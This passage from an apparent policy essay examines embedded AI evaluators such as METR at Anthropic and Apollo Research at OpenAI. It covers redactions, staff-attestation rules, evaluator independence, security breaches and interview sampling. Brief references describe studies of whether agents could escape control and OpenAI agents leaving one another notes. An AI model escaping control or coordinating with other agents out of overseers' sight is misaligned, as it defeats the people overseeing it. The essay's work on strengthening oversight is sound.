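Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but the measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and most readers would have taken "not yet" to mean a figure well below 2. Whoever wrote the private version already knew about the uncertainty, so METR told the public what insiders knew rather than discovering a hidden problem. An employee who did the same could have lost their job. Publishing what insiders already know may turn out to be the most common use of embedded evaluators.

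### Who decides what gets published

The public still has to take much of METR's November assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say that it had relied on evidence it could not show. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

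Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's spring assessment of four companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due to the subject. Information about whether agents could escape control can embarrass a company, but information about how the company speeds up its research is very valuable to a rival. Evaluators should therefore expect the heaviest redactions when they study whatever gives a lab its lead.

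The open letter's conditions would not have forced Anthropic to publish this evidence, because they allow redactions that protect intellectual property. A second organisation could have read the unredacted evidence and said whether it agreed with METR. Redactions could also expire. If Anthropic made about two years of ordinary progress in the past year, a secret from last winter is already much less valuable, so a delay of 12 or 18 months might be enough.

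The terms for Apollo Research's work at OpenAI rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. They also let Apollo explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

The rule on conversations with staff is more worrying. Apollo Research may not publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This prevents evaluators from publishing gossip, which matters because a single engineer may well be wrong. But it also gives the company some control over what the public learns from these conversations. Suppose staff make eight reassuring statements and four worrying ones, and OpenAI attests to all the reassuring ones but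 only one of the worrying ones. Readers would see a ratio of eight to one instead of the two to one that the evaluators heard.

Apollo Research can say when OpenAI declines to attest to something, so readers would at least know that three statements were missing. But asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI that someone has told an evaluator about the matter, and the company may be able to guess who. Evaluators can protect that person by looking for the same fact in the logs and citing those instead, which is another reason to give them wide access to records.

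### Guests with no power to stay

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when they become inconvenient, but a lab can end or shrink a voluntary arrangement. Midway through the autumn study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR could report this but could not insist on the check. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. An evaluator in that position may soften its criticism without being asked. Only a law requiring access would remove the problem, though a fixed-term contract with public notice of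 any early end would reduce it.

METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. During the autumn study, one member of METR's team was also discussing a job with Anthropic, and later declined an offer. METR rightly disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. A rule against joining a lab within a year of assessing it would be firmer, but it might make evaluators harder to recruit, since labs want to hire the people who understand frontier training.

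METR's record is mildly reassuring because it has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports. It also agreed both times that the risk was low, which an honest reviewer would say if it were true and an overly friendly one would say regardless. A better test will come when an evaluator concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

The objection about numbers is partly right. The equivalent of two and a half people can answer one well-chosen question about a company but can't watch everything it does. Six people can do more, and AI tools help, but a team of that size will always depend on staff to tell it where to look.

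### Secrets on both sides

Every outside organisation also gives spies another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to access public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. It called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

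Anthropic's decision to provide the equipment should help, because METR then has less need to store the company's secrets on its own computers. But *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that evaluators may also need to keep their test questions private, since a test loses its value once a developer has seen it. An evaluator who runs a private test on a lab's laptop may reveal the questions to the lab. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss safeguards for remote testing that would protect both sides, but remote testing gives up the conversations and documents that make embedding worthwhile. For most tests, it would be enough for the lab to agree in writing not to inspect or train on the evaluators' material.

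METR also works with rival companies, so its staff could accidentally carry a technical secret from one to another. Using a separate team for each company would prevent this, but staff could then no longer compare companies. Someone who has seen how two labs handle the same alert can much more easily notice when one of them handles it badly.

### What colleagues can do that visitors can't

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedding as a complement to other outside oversight, not a replacement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly writes that third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal checks. Labs have an obvious interest in keeping control of their own checks, but the industry body is right on this point, because outsiders see too little of the daily work to notice most problems first.

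Interviews can miss a problem that few staff know about. METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. If 5% of a company's staff know about some bad practice, 15 people chosen at random will include at least one of them about 54% of the time. If only 1% know, the chance falls to 14%. Someone who knows about the practice also has to mention it in the interview. Evaluators would be much more likely to learn of a problem if staff who knew about it came to them.

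Staff will talk to outside evaluators only if they know they are allowed to. At OpenAI, the dispute over Korbak's communication with METR has probably made people more cautious, and SB 53 does not cover reports to outside evaluators. A lab that admits evaluators should therefore tell all staff in writing what they may discuss, and promise not to ask evaluators who said what. Evaluators could also hold open office hours and invite dozens of people for routine conversations, so that a visit would not mark someone as a complainer.

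Evaluators could add most where colleagues have already failed. When OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving one another notes in May, the company needed someone without a deadline to ask what would happen next, and to tell the board if nobody had a good answer. An evaluator could not have stopped the tests, but directors can, so the open letter's demand that evaluators have direct access to directors is one of its most valuable conditions.

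Evaluators are also well placed to check whether staff dismiss problems too easily, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with flawed training environments. Each month, they could draw 100 dismissed flags at random and judge them again. If staff were wrong about 3% of all dismissed flags, the sample would include at least one of those mistakes about 95% of the time. At ten minutes a flag, this would take one evaluator about two days.
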